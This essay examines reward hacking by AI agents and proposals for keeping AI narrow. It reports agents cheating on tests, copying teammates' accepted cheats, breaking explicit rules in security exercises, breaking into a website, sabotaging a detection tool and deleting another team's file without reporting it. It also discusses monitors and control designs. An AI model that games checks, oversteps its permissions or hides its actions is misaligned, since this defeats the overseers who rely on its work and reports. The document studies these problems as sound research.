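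In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated their behaviour in August. The incident was one of a series of cheating episodes that prompted *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026). In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests such as a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

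The experiments on language models therefore support two of the claims about general agents. First, rewarding cheating on some tasks during training can lead a model to behave worse on others, so a faulty reward can become a faulty goal. Second, sabotaging a detection tool required some understanding of how people supervise models, which an agent trained only to play CoastRunners could not have had.

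### Learning to cheat from a colleague

An agent can also pick up cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

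Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Vaid changed only the cheat's label, and most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". After an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down, 34% of agents still cheated.

Vaid also tested for transfer by giving agents a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

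The models' weights did not change in these experiments, so the results directly support the claim that what an agent sees after its evaluation can change its behavior. An agent that passed every test on its own might cheat most of the time after a week in a team. However, the cheating rate was 32% even without any bad example, which suggests that the set-up itself encouraged cheating. Agents may have taken the statement about visible tests as a description of what the user wanted.

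### How often do current agents cheat?

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

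| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least, taking the first seven places, while several models with openly available weights were among the worst. This wide range suggests that RL on many tasks does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

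Rates like these depend heavily on the test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests that set explicit rules and did not prompt any model to cheat. All five models broke the rules, and when asked afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that rarely cheats when tidying a disk may cheat more often on a security puzzle with no easy honest solution.

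The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so they solved only 26.1% of the exercises honestly. A strict warning that listed the forbidden methods and threatened failure cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

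Counting the cheats is difficult. UK AISI used another language model to read through the records, and it treats its figures as minimums because this monitor can miss things. NIST, the US standards agency, presents its counts as what its tool detected, not as a definite measure of any model's behaviour. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a judge, but this works only for the planted loopholes.

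Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the tracker's results raise a natural worry that a model that cheats when little is at stake will also cheat when a lot is. This is a claim about transfer, and Anthropic's experiments make it plausible. The tracker doesn't test it, because that would require following the same models on higher-stakes tasks.

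The tracker also cannot show whether general agents cheat more than narrow ones, because all 20 models are general. The models also differ in size, training tasks, safety training, and how carefully their developers repaired faulty checks. If anything, the ranking goes against the idea that more capable models cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers who are good at building capable models may also be good at preventing cheating, or their models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

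The experiments by Denison's team and Anthropic varied whether training rewarded cheating, but not how many kinds of task it covered. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same amount of RL and the same share of faulty checks, one on a few kinds of task and the other on hundreds, then test both on tasks new to each. The broadly trained copy might learn that checks can be fooled everywhere, or it might learn what people want from the tasks with sound checks, as the CoinRun agent learned the intended goal from a few randomly placed coins.

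## Would keeping agents narrow make them safer?

Some researchers already think general agents are risky enough that developers should build something else without waiting for such an experiment. They disagree about whether to limit a system's tasks, its goals, or the combination of generality with other capabilities.

### Many services instead of one agent

The earliest of these proposals is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Drexler (2019) set out in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In CAIS, each AI service does one bounded job, such as translating a document, and stops when the job is done. When someone needs a new kind of task done, separate development services design, test and deliver a service for it. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, but no single system would both teach itself new skills and pursue broad goals in the world.

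Under CAIS, separate services would handle the office agent's 400 unpaid invoices. One would read the supplier and amount from each invoice, another would look for the matching approval, and a third would draft questions to the finance department. Ordinary software would make the payment only if an approval existed. No service would have the job of clearing the backlog, so training would not reward any of them for forging approvals. Testers can sample each service's work much as they would a Go program's games. Developers can also restrict the information each service receives, reset the service to a saved state after every job, and have competing services check its output.

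A system can have broad knowledge and still do only one bounded job. Drexler points out that a translation system might benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but would use that knowledge only to translate.

Testing services separately doesn't test how they interact, and 200 services form 19,900 pairs. Drexler acknowledges that services might together start to behave like an agent with harmful aims, and says ways to avoid this need more study.

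The obvious difficulty with keeping agents narrow is cost. Developers now pretrain one large model and sell it for almost every kind of task, although Drexler thought the practical incentives for building general agents were "surprisingly weak". After the initial training, each extra task costs developers little. A customer with an unusual problem can give it to a general agent without waiting for anyone to assemble the right services.

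Drexler could reply that CAIS is about how people organise AI systems, not which network is inside them. His later *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applies the idea to large language models. On this view, the invoice reader and the approval checker could be copies of the same general model with different permissions. The separate permissions would still prevent the invoice reader from making payments, but sharing a model would weaken the checks, which Drexler says depend on diversity. Two copies of one model probably share blind spots, as both sides did in KataGo's self-play.

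People can also combine services into an agent. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build unsafe agents unless others prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have very capable services to help control them. This depends on the services being built first, but companies are already selling general agents.

### Understanding without goals

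In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose keeping an AI system's broad knowledge but removing its goals. They argue that to escape human control, a system needs intelligence, "affordances" (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that estimates the chance of rain does not prefer either outcome. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Because a narrow agent has limited intelligence, they think people might be able to run it safely, although several narrow agents could collude.

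Their own design, Scientist AI, has no goals and can act only by giving probabilities. One part, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and can be stated briefly:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. For example, the chance that an action does harm is

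P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action), with the sum over all the theories.

Suppose an invoice has no approval, either because someone lost the approval or because the invoice is fake. The second theory takes two more bits to state, which divides its weight by four, but the evidence is twice as likely if it is true. The two theories therefore have weights of 1 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If paying does harm 1% of the time under the first theory and 90% under the second, the overall chance of harm is about 31%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the chance at 1%.

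Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail on other agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. With a limit of 5%, it would block this payment. They plan to build an early version of Scientist AI by training an existing language model further, and a later version from scratch, without RL or imitation of people.

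In theory, each question has one correct probability given the data, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. The system then can't choose an answer for its effect on the reader. In practice, a neural network only approximates that probability, and researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields. A guardrail can also be too cautious, as the "blocker" in Kenton and colleagues' lava grids probably was.

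The main weakness of the plan is that a short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The program would query it for what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, feed the result back and repeat. The program would supply the goal, memory and actions that the designers had left out. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger, along with the simpler one that someone might ask for help with a weapon.

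Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers. This could work while the developer controls access, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the system without the screen. The researchers accept that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties are needed too. Scientist AI would therefore do more to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse.

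### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would allow systems to be autonomous, general or highly intelligent, but not all three at once. He would accept AlphaGo because it is narrow and easy to control. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a model that only answers questions may be general and capable but does not act on its own. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI".

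He would enforce the separation mainly through liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody had been careless, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Ordinary liability would apply if the developer showed that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. As a backstop, governments would cap the computing used to create a model at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second.

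Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Progress on one tends to bring progress on the others, and a general, capable model may be easy to make autonomous. For example, a model that answers questions about invoices becomes an office agent once someone connects it to the payment system. Aguirre suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or that avoid questions about what to do.

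The cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, after five years developers could match today's 10²⁷-operation model with about 10²⁵ operations, well under the cap.

In the essay's chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that if we give up general agents, "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that we already have biologists and physicists, who need powerful tools rather than replacements. He concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this a real loss. He says almost everyone could still benefit later if AGI turned out to be worth building, though that argument is less persuasive for people who are already ill.

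Narrowness also does little to prevent misuse. A person who wants a chemical weapon now has to find and persuade a team of chemists, but a specialised AI system might replace them. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. He also wants strong limits on which systems developers may release publicly, because users can usually strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights.

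### How EU law uses generality

The European Union's AI Act already treats general models differently, though it doesn't ban them. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can do many different tasks competently and can form part of many other products (quoted in Open Future, 2025).

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission added a rough test based on training computation. Under its guidelines of July 18, 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with 10 billion weights reaches this threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token.

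The law firm Freshfields stresses that the test is only an indication. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing it took to train, and a smaller model can count if it handles a broad enough range of tasks. A Go program would fall outside the definition at any size. AdA is harder to place because it can learn a huge number of tasks, but all of them are in one simulated world.

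The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Models on the market before the rules applied have until August 2, 2027 to comply under the 2025 guidance, EUbusiness reports in *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

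The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their use, so it rightly covers narrow systems that can do harm. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Aguirre argues that the Act is too lenient on AGI and superintelligence, because it does not class either as an unacceptable risk.

The amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of how much a model's capabilities change after release. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The guidelines' indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training computing. A new harness uses no training computing, yet two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score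 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Testing agents that stay general

If companies keep using general agents, evaluators can test them on unfamiliar work. The office agent's developers could leave whole kinds of task, such as payroll and contracts, out of training, then test the agent on them and record whether it breaks rules as well as whether it succeeds. Holding out only individual invoices would be much less informative. In CoinRun, testing on more levels with the coin in its usual place would never have exposed the agents' wrong goal.

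In testing an agent, the number of different kinds of task matters more than the number of runs. If an agent behaves well on 20 held-out kinds of task, a tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves on fewer than about 14% of kinds. This assumes the 20 are a fair sample of the work to come. A thousand more runs on the same 20 would not lower that figure.

Evaluators also need to repeat their tests when the agent's tools, permissions, harness or memory change. To check the effect of memory, they could copy the office agent's notes after a month of work and rerun the original tests with those notes loaded. Running every test after every change would cost too much, so a company might run a short set each week and the full set after a major change.

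Between tests, people have to watch what the agent does. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest reviewing its decisions afterwards, or designing the agent to shut down and alert someone when a measurement leaves its permitted range. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

### Agents that ask for help or stop

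An agent could also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and ask a person what to do. Suppose every invoice in the office agent's training had an approval. Both "pay every invoice" and "pay only approved invoices" would fit that training, so the agent couldn't tell from experience alone which rule its developers meant. If an unapproved invoice arrived, the agent could find out by asking before it paid.

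It is hard for an agent to know when to ask for help. In 2024 Tu Trinh and colleagues gave agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze a mentor that could take over. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not detect that the goal had moved, probably because every object on the screen still looked familiar. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better. That rule suits a game in which the agent wanders, but it would not stop an office agent from making a bad payment in one second.

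There is some theoretical support for having agents ask for help. Stuart Russell and two colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can learn to perform almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee holds in the long run, so it can't be used to predict how many questions the agent will need to ask in its first month.

When no mentor is available, an agent can stop. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that language-model agents tend to carry on despite signs of danger. Telling them they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harm, raised their safety by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. But this method relies on the agent's cooperation. An agent trying to hide a forged approval would have no reason to report that it was unsure.

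Asking also takes people's time. If an office agent handles 200 tasks a day and asks about 5% of them, it asks ten questions. A hundred such agents would ask 1,000 questions a day, and at two minutes each, answering them would take more than 33 hours. A company could have its agents ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, but the agents would then have to judge correctly which actions those are.
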